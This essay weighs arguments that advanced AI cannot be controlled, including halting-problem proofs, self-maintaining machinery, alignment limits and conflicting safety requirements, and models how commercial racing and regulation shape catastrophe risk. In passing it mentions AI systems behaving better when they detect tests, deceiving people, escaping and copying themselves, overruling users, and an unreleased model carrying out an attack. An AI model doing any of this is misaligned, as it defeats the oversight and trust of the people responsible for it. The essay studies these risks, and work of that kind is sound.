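Nobody has proved that people can control a highly capable AI system, even in principle. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) concludes that AI safety research assumes they can without proof. Yampolskiy writes that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. He then argues that complete control is impossible.

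Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asks how humanity can stay safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that some easier cases have solutions. For example, engineers can fully check a program that plays noughts and crosses.

To explain what control might mean, he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that she needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for an order and takes her to the gym, because it has decided that exercise would do her good.

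Yampolskiy argues that each type of control gives up some safety or some control. Explicit control fails when someone orders the machine to "Disobey!", because obeying that order means disobeying it. Delegated control leaves the decisions to the machine. If the machine acts on what a wiser, future humanity would want, it serves those imagined people rather than anyone alive today. He regards implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

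The "Disobey!" paradox shows only that no machine can obey every order. A car that ignored that order and drove on safely would not endanger anyone. The point about delegated control is stronger, since a machine that overrules people for their own good takes a decision away from them. But people could delegate most decisions and still keep a few limits. The passenger could let the car choose the route, as long as it always stopped when she told it to.

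Yampolskiy also collects impossibility results from other fields. In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, a regulator that works only by reacting to errors can never eliminate them, because without an error it has nothing to react to. A thermostat, for example, can't hold a room at exactly 20 degrees, but it can keep the room between 19 and 21, which is good enough for the people in it.

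Other impossibility arguments also rule out perfect control but leave open control that is good enough. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as predicting everything an AI does and ensuring that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. One of its arguments uses Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove its own reliability. An AI that relied on such a system could not fully prove that a more powerful successor was safe. Haider still recommends managing the risk and accepting a small error rate, which would make little sense if no advanced system could be controlled at all.

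Yampolskiy agrees that AI can be made safer but doesn't think that is enough. He writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's survival is at stake.

Whether he is right depends on how the risk changes over time. If a system has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. It rises to about 63 per cent over a thousand years and eventually approaches certainty. But if the annual chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year as engineers learn more, the total chance stays below 2 per cent however long the system runs.

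### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on people who think control is possible, but he also quotes researchers who disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone might invent, so a single working design would refute it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks that early failures to solve a problem reveal little about how hard it is unless they produce a proof of impossibility. He adds that such a proof would help everyone agree not to build dangerous systems.

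The burden of proof should depend on what someone wants to do. A drug company can begin research without proving that a drug will work, but it has to show that the drug is safe enough before selling it. Similarly, researchers looking for a way to control advanced AI need only a reasonable chance of finding one. A company that wants to build a system more capable than people should have to show that it can control the system, because other people would suffer most of the harm if it were wrong. Anyone who wants to abandon control research as hopeless needs an argument that covers every possible design.

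The lack of proof that control is possible is therefore a good reason not to build such a system yet, but it is not a good reason to stop looking for a method. Computer scientists often work on problems without knowing whether a solution exists. For example, they have spent decades looking for a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers without knowing whether there is one.

### A program that checks every program

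The best-known impossibility proof about AI control starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applied it to the program's own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist.

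Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use Turing's result to prove that nobody can write a perfect harm checker:

1. Suppose that a harm-checking program exists. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program, T, and any input, I. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself.
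3. Write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T stops, carries out an instruction that harms people.
4. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
5. Give the new program to the harm checker. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
6. The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the harm checker can't exist.

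This proves that there is no general test. To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, receive any input and take at least one harmful action. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that no single algorithm can do this in every case.

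The definition used by Alfonseca and colleagues requires a strategy that never allows a harmful action and never blocks a harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious gatekeeper that allows only actions it has proved safe. Such a gatekeeper would never allow a harmful action as long as its proofs and their assumptions were correct, but it would block many harmless ones, perhaps so many that the machine would be useless. They also accept that approximate methods could bring the error rate close to zero.

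Reports of the result overstated it. The Max Planck Society's headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, claims that no controllable system can exist, but the article explains only that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would cause harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are very simple theoretical computers that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general procedure can identify them. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether the best known five-state machine, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the champion, because about 40 others might have run longer and beaten it. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was. People can therefore settle a particular case of a problem that has no general solution, but this one took 35 years to settle after the machine was discovered, and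 an advanced AI would be far more complicated.

### Choosing systems simple enough to check

Builders only have to check the program they intend to run, not every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies threats to humanity, makes this point with an analogy to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

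CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that surpasses people at every task they routinely face but never runs arbitrary code. They could also start with a few components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that keep the proof valid. CSER accepts that complex programs may still have unforeseen consequences, and regards this as a serious source of risk.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the reply. They argue that engineers can formally verify only very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take information from the whole world. They see no way to avoid this if people want machines to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

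Competition makes their counter-reply more convincing. AI agents already write and run their own code, and a company whose agent could run only approved routines would probably lose customers to its rivals. But this is a prediction about what people will build, and control would still be possible if engineers designed a controllable system and customers chose a more dangerous one. Because a method protects nobody if builders refuse to use it, the counter-reply supports the claim that there will be no method in time.

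### Machines that maintain themselves

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from him, make a much stronger claim. They believe that no fully self-sufficient AI could remain safe for people in the long run, even if its designers gave it good intentions. By self-sufficient they mean machinery that can make and replace all its own parts without human help, from mining the metals to manufacturing the chips. Their argument has five steps:

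1. The machinery has to replace parts that wear out and keep learning new code, so its components change over time.
2. Some changes affect the surroundings in ways that help the changed components last longer or multiply. Those components become more common, whether or not any machine intends it.
3. Machines need different conditions from people. Making chips requires extreme heat and toxic chemicals, for example, and hardware can work without oxygen.
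4. The machinery can measure and correct only a small part of its effects on the world, whereas evolution acts on all of them.
5. The environment therefore drifts towards what the machines need, until people can no longer survive in it. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

Ellen compares the process to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that alters rats' brains so that they lose their fear of the smell of cats. Cats then eat the rats, and the parasite reproduces inside the cats. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but still ends up serving the parasite's reproduction.

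The fourth step is the weakest, because a controller doesn't need to track every effect to keep people alive. A submarine's crew can't track every molecule their equipment gives off, but they can measure oxygen, carbon dioxide and a list of poisons, and correct the air whatever caused the problem. Machines designed to protect people might do the same for the planet. Ellen replies that people depend on too many conditions for any controller to cover, and that as the machinery changes, it would interact with the world in ways its original safeguards weren't designed to handle. That may be true, but a controller that misses most effects could still catch the lethal ones.

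The second step is also open to doubt, because evolution needs variations that pass from one copy to the next. A computer can compare each new copy of a program with the original and reject it if even one character differs. Copying errors could therefore be far rarer than mutations in bacteria, although code could still change as the machinery learned.

One critic of Landry and Ellen pointed out that most Hindus in India don't eat beef, and suggested that an intelligent society of machines might similarly refuse to exploit the Earth. Ellen answered that cows and people need almost the same environment, so the comparison doesn't apply to machines. The critic also objected that the argument might show that building such machines is unwise, but not that controlling them is logically impossible. Ellen responded that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

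Both can be right about this. A serious possibility that self-sufficient machinery would escape control within 500 years is a good argument against building it. But Ellen gives a verbal argument, not a formal proof, and it applies only to machines that no longer need people. It wouldn't cover a very capable system that still relied on human miners and factory workers.

### Guarantees in an open world

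*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, November 2026) makes a more limited case than its title suggests. Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, gives three reasons why alignment can't be a complete solution to AI safety: people don't agree on a fixed set of values for AI to follow, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will follow even a fixed set wherever people use it, and systems that are safe individually may cause harm together.

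People disagree about values, which makes alignment hard to define, especially since AI systems may change what people want. This disagreement matters less for the control problem, because people with very different values could still agree that a system must not copy itself onto other computers.

Großmann's claim that there is no guarantee rests partly on results showing how hard it is to check neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Even for simple properties of a common type of network, the problem is NP-complete, which means that in the worst case every known method takes time that grows extremely quickly with the network's size. A network with 10 units that can each be on or off has 1,024 possible patterns. With 300 units, it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods can often skip most of these patterns, but no known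 method always can.

Testing can't provide complete certainty either. If a system passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. Passing 3,000 tests would therefore suggest fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses. But this is reliable only if the tests resemble real use, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety tests.

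Großmann concedes that developers can solve narrow, clearly specified problems under restricted conditions, and that worst-case results don't mean every system is hard to check. He also agrees that approximate alignment is good enough for many uses, but rare failures add up. For example, a hypothetical system that fails once in 10 million requests and handles a billion requests a day would fail 100 times a day. That would be tolerable if the failures were rude replies, but people might not survive even one in which the system escaped and copied itself.

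Großmann's point about groups rests on experiments with current models. In one, teams of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but followed ethical principles less well. He admits that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. He concludes that safety needs continuous monitoring and repair, and says alignment research remains valuable.

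### Requirements that conflict

Some safety problems may be unsolvable because people want AI to meet too many requirements at once. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a colleague unhappy, and it refused. When they instead claimed to fear that a colleague would do this to them, it listed tactics to watch for, which a bully could also use.

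In their October paper, Mattsson and colleagues model this as a contest between a defender and an attacker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI knows how to play the contest better than either side. They prove that the AI can't meet all three of these requirements:

- Its advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one contest, its advice isn't enough for the attacker to work out his.
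- It can't tell the two apart, so both receive the same advice.

An invented example shows why. Each night a guard watches either the front or the back door of a shop. A burglar who finds the front unguarded steals £3,000, and one who finds the back unguarded steals £1,000. The guard's best plan is to watch the front on three nights out of four, chosen at random, because the burglar can then expect only £750 whichever door he tries. If the AI publishes this plan, the burglar can easily calculate his own best plan, which is to try the front one night in four, so that the guard expects to lose £750 whichever door she watches.

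Anyone could solve a contest this small without help. In a contest with thousands of options, the hard part is finding the few that matter, and advice that reveals them to the defender also reveals them to the attacker. The AI's advice creates the conflict only if the attacker couldn't have solved the contest alone. Whether the attacker could have done so depends on an unproved conjecture about what computers can calculate quickly.

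The AI can meet any two of the requirements by advising the defender privately, advising everyone, or saying nothing. In practice, a company could vet its users, although attackers may pretend to be defenders. It could also give everyone less precise advice, but Mattsson and colleagues note that market pressure discourages companies from making their products less useful to honest customers.

The conflict doesn't always arise. In another of their models, the AI knows facts that neither side does. Publishing all of them leaves the defender's expected score at 0.5, the same as with no advice, but publishing only some raises it to 0.75.

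This work concerns misuse more than the control problem, because the AI in the model never resists anyone. But it does show that safety requirements can each be reasonable and still be impossible to satisfy together. If the three requirements can't all be met, developers have to decide which one to relax.

### Which claims the arguments support

| Argument | Claim it supports | How far |
|---|---|---|
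| Yampolskiy: nobody has shown that control is possible | None by itself | Leaves all but the general test open |
| Yampolskiy and Haider: perfect control is impossible | No full guarantee | Strong, but allows imperfect control |
| Alfonseca and colleagues: no perfect harm checker | No general test | Proved |
| Competitive systems will be too complex to verify | No method in time | Plausible, but depends on what people choose to build |
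| Landry and Ellen: self-sufficient machines drift out of control | No controllable system | Unproved, and limited to machines that don't need people |
| Großmann: no guarantees in open-ended use | No full guarantee | Strong for complex systems, but not for every narrow problem |
| Mattsson and colleagues: safety requirements can conflict | No full guarantee | Proved for a set of contests in which the AI can't tell who is asking |

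No one can prove whether anyone will find a method in time. People can only make forecasts, and these vary widely. Yampolskiy quotes one writer who put the chance of successful alignment, in a narrow sense, at about 80 per cent, and another who gave humanity about a 1 per cent chance of solving a harder version within 20 years. Yudkowsky once said that he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years and no penalty for failure. The time available depends on how quickly people do safety research and build more capable systems, and commercial interests can change both.

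## Whether interests would change the outcome if control is impossible

If nobody can control very advanced AI by any method, it may seem not to matter that commerce slowed the search for one. The argument for this view has two premises:

1. If control is impossible, no amount of safety research will achieve it.
2. Commercial and institutional interests affect the outcome only by helping or hindering safety research.

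Even if control is impossible, interests still matter because they affect whether companies build a system they can't control. They would make no difference if they worked only through research, since research can't achieve the impossible. Similarly, if no drug can cure a certain disease, it doesn't matter that a drug company spent too little on looking for a cure, but it matters a great deal whether the company sells patients a poison.

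### A model with two ways to lower the risk

A simple model with invented numbers separates the effect of research from the effect of the decision to build. It has three quantities:

- p is the chance that the control problem has a solution.
- q is the chance that researchers find the solution in time, if there is one.
- b is the chance that somebody builds the system without a solution, which the model assumes is fatal.

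Researchers have a solution in time with probability p × q, so they lack one with probability 1 − pq. The risk of catastrophe is therefore:

Risk = b(1 − pq)

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, researchers have a solution in 20 per cent of cases. If b is 0.9, somebody builds the system anyway in 90 per cent of the other 80 per cent, so the risk is 72 per cent.

| Case | p | q | b | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
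| Control may be possible | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 72% |
| Better safety research | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 63% |
| More restraint | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% |
| Control is impossible | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Better safety research | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 90% |
| More restraint | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60% |

If commercial pressure holds research back, lowering q from 0.6 to 0.4, the risk rises by 9 percentage points if control may be possible and doesn't change if control is impossible. If commercial pressure raises b from 0.6 to 0.9, the risk rises by 24 points in the first case and 30 in the second. The decision to build therefore matters more if control is impossible, because no later discovery could prevent the harm from building recklessly.

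The model treats b as independent of the other two quantities, which is unrealistic. A company has a reason to carry on if it expects to find a method soon, and a reason to stop if it has given up hope. Beliefs about control therefore affect the risk even when they are false.

### What interests can still change

Commercial interests affect b most directly. A company that owes its suppliers billions of dollars for chips has to earn that money, and a more capable model is the obvious way to do it. Interests can also lower b. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover a company that trains a system nobody knows how to stop.

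Interests also affect whether anyone investigates if control is impossible. Suppose it is, and convincing evidence of this would lower b from 0.9 to 0.3. If there is an even chance that researchers will find such evidence and people will believe it, the risk falls from 90 to 60 per cent. If nobody pays for the research, the risk stays at 90 per cent. AI companies have little reason to fund a proof that they should abandon their most ambitious product. A professor who has spent 15 years on methods of control may not want to find one either. Some people in the AI safety field have suggested that charities that spend tens of millions of dollars looking for a solution should also spend a few million on finding out whether one exists.

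Even a sound proof that AI cannot be controlled might not persuade anyone. Any proof about a real machine needs assumptions about how the machine works. If a university group published such a proof, a company could fund papers that question its weakest assumption. Those papers could all be correct and still lead politicians to conclude that the experts disagree and that there is no need to act.

If control is impossible, partial successes in safety research can make a catastrophe more likely by giving false reassurance. Suppose a company's monitoring program catches 99 per cent of unauthorised actions by today's AI agents. Directors may conclude that the same approach will work on a system far more capable than people, although nobody has tested it on one. Let b be the chance that people would build such a system without believing they had a solution, and f the chance that they wrongly believe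 they have one. If they always build the system when they believe this, the chance of building it without a solution rises from b to f + (1 − f)b. For example, if b is 0.6 and f is 0.25, the chance rises from 60 to 70 per cent.

False reassurance can also cancel the benefit of research when control may be possible. With p at 0.5 and b at 0.6, raising q from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the risk from 48 to 42 per cent. But if the same research also creates a 21 per cent chance of false confidence, the risk returns to about 48 per cent. Companies probably make this worse, because they have a commercial reason to advertise tests their models pass. Research into failures has the opposite effect. A paper showing that every known method of control gets weaker as models improve could lower b, even if it offered no solution.

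Companies could also choose weaker systems that people can control. A hospital that wants help reading scans doesn't need a system its engineers can't control. To stop at a safe level, companies need to know where control begins to fail, which safety research could reveal. The direction of that research therefore matters even if the control problem has no solution. A company that studies only how to make its next model more reliable may pass the limit without noticing.

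Yampolskiy argues that full control of AI is impossible, but he does not conclude that safety work is useless. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, published in Daily Philosophy, he writes that humanity's best chance of protecting itself is a balance between human control and machine autonomy. People with a commercial interest in giving machines more autonomy will affect that balance.

### If competition makes building inevitable

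Some people reply that competition will lead somebody to build the system whatever any one company decides. If so, b is 1 in the model. If control is also impossible, the risk is 100 per cent and no interest can change it.

Some evidence supports this reply. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter stating that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Governments have also encouraged the race. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

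The reply is much stronger when only one company changes its mind. Suppose five developers each have an independent 37 per cent chance of building the system. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90 per cent. If one developer drops out, that chance falls only to 84 per cent. But if a common rule halves each developer's chance, the overall chance falls to 64 per cent. Commercial interests are part of why all five are racing, so those interests can matter a great deal even if no company can change the outcome alone.

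The cost of frontier models also makes it less plausible that an uncontrollable system will inevitably be built. A developer needs many billions of dollars' worth of chips, which investors fund because they expect a profit. Investors who expected a system to be uncontrollable might refuse to fund it, and few other people could. Cheaper chips and better methods would gradually make their money less necessary, so their refusal might only delay the system.

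Even if a catastrophe were certain to follow the system's arrival, delaying that arrival from 2030 to 2050 would be worthwhile, because it would give everyone alive another 20 years. Most people would see this as a difference in outcome, though someone who counts only whether the catastrophe ever happens would not.

The usual argument for racing, that a rival must not get there first, also depends on control being possible, or on people thinking it is. A government that builds a controllable system first may gain power over its rivals. If nobody can control the system, winning the race gives the government no power and may destroy it along with everyone else.

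### Whether self-interest would stop everyone

If everyone were certain that control was impossible, self-interest could plausibly prevent a catastrophe, because nobody would build a system that would kill them too. This argument is much weaker when people are only fairly sure.

An invented example shows why. A company values building and controlling the system at 1, a rival's success at 0.3 and a catastrophe at 0. If nobody builds the system, all the companies keep selling weaker ones, an outcome the company values at 0.6. The example assumes that a company finishes first if it decides to build.

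Suppose the company believes there is a 90 per cent chance that any such system would cause a catastrophe. If it builds the system, its expected payoff is 0.1. If it thinks a rival is 95 per cent likely to build one, its expected payoff from holding back is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.6, or about 0.06. It therefore does better by building, even though it expects the system to kill everyone. If it thought the rival only 50 per cent likely to build, its expected payoff from holding back would be about 0.32, and it would hold back.

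| Chance of catastrophe, as the company sees it | The company builds if it thinks a rival's chance of building is above |
|---|---|
| 30% | It builds even if no rival would |
| 50% | 22% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 90% | 88% |
| 100% | It never gains by building |

Distrust of rivals matters most when companies are uncertain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent will hold back only if it is fairly confident that its rivals will too. Holding back is easier when weaker systems are profitable, because the company has more to lose. The threshold in the 50 per cent row is the highest chance of rivals going ahead at which the company would still hold back. If it valued selling weaker systems at 0.9 instead of 0.6, that threshold would rise from 22 to 53 per cent. A commercial interest can therefore be a reason to stop, as long as the safe product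 makes enough money.

The argument is also weaker because some developers might not believe a proof that AI cannot be controlled. Inventors kept finding backers for perpetual-motion machines long after physicists had ruled them out. If ten developers each have a 90 per cent chance of accepting the proof, and decide independently, the chance that all ten accept it is about 35 per cent. In practice they would read the same proof and talk to the same experts, so the chance would probably be higher, but the outcome would still depend on the least convinced developer.

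Self-interest gives little protection against distant harm. Landry thinks self-sufficient machinery would make the Earth uninhabitable for people within 500 years. Even if he could prove it, an executive who built the machinery might live comfortably to 90. To decide against building it, she would need to care about people born centuries later, and her company's finances would give her no reason to.

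Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why the company would notice that it was wrong, or why it would then stop. The promise would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance which results would change its mind, and let outsiders judge whether they had occurred. Otherwise, the people who judge whether AI can be built safely will include many whose wealth depends on the answer.

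### The answer for each meaning of "unsolvable"

Even if there is no general test for safe programs, interests matter just as much. Researchers can still look for particular designs that people can check, and commercial pressure can still lead companies to choose designs that are harder to check.

Even if control cannot be fully guaranteed, research can still make failure less likely. Suppose safety work could cut a system's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10 to 1 per cent, and a company skips it to meet a launch date. The system would not be guaranteed safe either way, but skipping the work leaves a catastrophe ten times as likely. Interests therefore affect both how good the safeguards are and how much remaining risk a company will accept.

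If nobody finds a way to control AI in time, interests may be part of the reason. Suppose that at the present pace of research a method is 30 years away, while the system that needs it is 10 years away. Doubling the pace would bring the method forward to 15 years from now, which is still too late. Delaying the system by 6 years wouldn't be enough alone either. With both changes, the method would arrive a year before the system. A forecast that no method will be found in time assumes that companies and governments will go on behaving much as they do now, so it can't show that their behaviour is irrelevant.

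If systems at a certain level of capability can't be controlled, safety research can't make them safe. Interests still matter because they affect whether anyone builds such a system, whether people look for evidence that control is impossible, and whether they choose weaker systems instead. Interests would be irrelevant to whether a catastrophe happens only if somebody were also certain to build the system.

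### Why a regulator can't promise both safety and speed

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a preprint dated November, considers a regulator who wants to guarantee both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe at any moment. The deadline limits how late any new level of capability may arrive, because a long delay could let a rival country take the lead. Gan finds that the regulator can't guarantee both without knowing that the productivity of safety research is above a certain minimum.

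The proof consists mostly of comparing two lengths of time. In Gan's scenario, which again uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, development takes 18 months at full speed and a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the regulator has 30 months in total.

1. Without any safety knowledge, simply running the final system would create a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe would probably happen within weeks.
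2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, equivalent to about a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe in a month. Safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the hazard 5.8 times.
3. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. Meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months.
4. If research were less productive, this would take longer. The minimum is 17.2 ÷ a months, where a is productivity as a fraction of what Gan assumes.
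5. When a is 0.57, the minimum is about 30 months. Below that, no rule can keep both promises.

If a is 0.5, for example, the company needs at least 34 months, which is past the deadline. As a approaches zero, the time needed grows without limit. A regulator who thinks safety research might achieve nothing has to give up either the ceiling or the deadline.

The calculation shows only when the task is impossible, because a company that spends all its computing power on safety never develops anything. Gan therefore also describes a plan that lets the company keep both promises if a is at least 0.69. The company does only safety research for 12 months. Because its computing power quadruples in that time, it can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and it spends the rest on more safety research. However, customers get no service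 for 30 months.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out | Can it promise both? | Loss of service to customers over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of Gan's assumption | No | |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown | |
| 69% | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 13% |
| 100% | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1% |

In the 69 per cent case, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. These percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions, but the basic result does not. Evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be useful to a regulator, and companies hold most of it. A company that exaggerates its progress could persuade a regulator to make a promise that is impossible to keep.

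Slowing down can even be harmful if safety research achieves nothing, because, as in Gan's earlier model, a slower company makes the same advances in capability but runs dangerous systems for longer. A rule that limited capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use models 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come near the end, when the systems are most dangerous.

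An early pause is an exception, since a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. This is because the first system is not very dangerous, and the company accumulates enough computing power during the pause to get through the later, more dangerous stages faster. The result assumes that faster progress doesn't make each increase in capability more dangerous.

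Gan's results about slowing down apply to companies that eventually finish the final system. Like his earlier model, they assume that the danger then ends. If control is impossible, that assumption makes little sense, because the finished system would still be dangerous. Taking a few extra months to build it would matter much less than whether anyone finished it. The results are a good argument against slowing down without a plan to learn something or to stop, but not against stopping at a weaker system.

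### Calls to slow down or stop

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing AI progress. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for people to understand. Amodei also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with aims like those of the Hugging Face attackers, but greater abilities, could take over the internet. He proposes placing independent evaluators inside every frontier company, setting common limits on progress among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

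Amodei argues for delay because he believes that another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them.

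In Gan's terms, Amodei wants something close to both a ceiling and a deadline. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, but says they could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. Whether this is possible depends on how productive safety research is. Gan accepts that having better models to study is a reason for optimism, but points out that it doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on. In his simulations, one way of enforcing the ceiling delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Amodei's year or two would be almost enough at half the assumed productivity and far too short at a quarter.

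If control is impossible, the extra time Amodei proposes helps only if people use it to find that out and then stop development. He says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, so his plan needs a further rule for what happens if two years of work produce no solution. Elon Musk, who supported the essay, suggested a weaker restraint. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would reduce misuse by customers but wouldn't prevent a system from escaping during development, and an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

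The July letter calls for less than Amodei does. Its signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, want the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a planned response to a panic.

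The tools would be useful whether or not control is possible. They could give researchers time to find a method if it is, and inspections could help countries check that nobody was building a forbidden system if it isn't. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. This matters for the self-interest argument because a company that wants to stop also needs to know that its rivals want to stop.

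However, the letter doesn't commit its signatories to using the tools, or specify what evidence should lead governments to use them. It also requires very little of their employers. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Their support shows that they would accept preparations for a slowdown, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept the slowdown itself.

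The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the world to stop building towards superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's position. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. They don't claim that alignment is impossible.

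MIRI's approach is in effect a strict risk ceiling with no deadline, so it avoids the conflict that Gan describes. It also works without anyone knowing whether the control problem has a solution. The stop ends when researchers find one, and if none exists it never ends, which is the right result. The main drawback is that people might wait decades for benefits they could have had sooner, particularly if regulators demanded more certainty than any research could provide. Somebody also has to decide when alignment is solved, and companies that have waited years to sell a product will want that decision to come early.

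A permanent stop would be hard to maintain. If a treaty had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it would collapse within 50 years would be about 64 per cent. The treaty would have to become more reliable over time to last. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) discusses a global pause that would ideally last for decades, during which people could study alignment, look for ways to increase human intelligence, or strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. If control is impossible, strengthening the pause is the most important of these, and governments would have to keep paying for inspections long after companies had lost interest in the research.

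Alexander also wants a backup plan in case no global pause happens. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their lead allowed and spend the time on alignment research. Just before less careful rivals caught up, they would release a superintelligence that they hoped was aligned. He opposes requiring careful companies to stop on their own regardless of whether others keep racing. His plan may be the best available if control is possible and the race can't be stopped. But if control is impossible, releasing the system would itself be catastrophic. The companies would have to recognise this in the final weeks, when their rivals were about to overtake them and their investors had been waiting months for a product.
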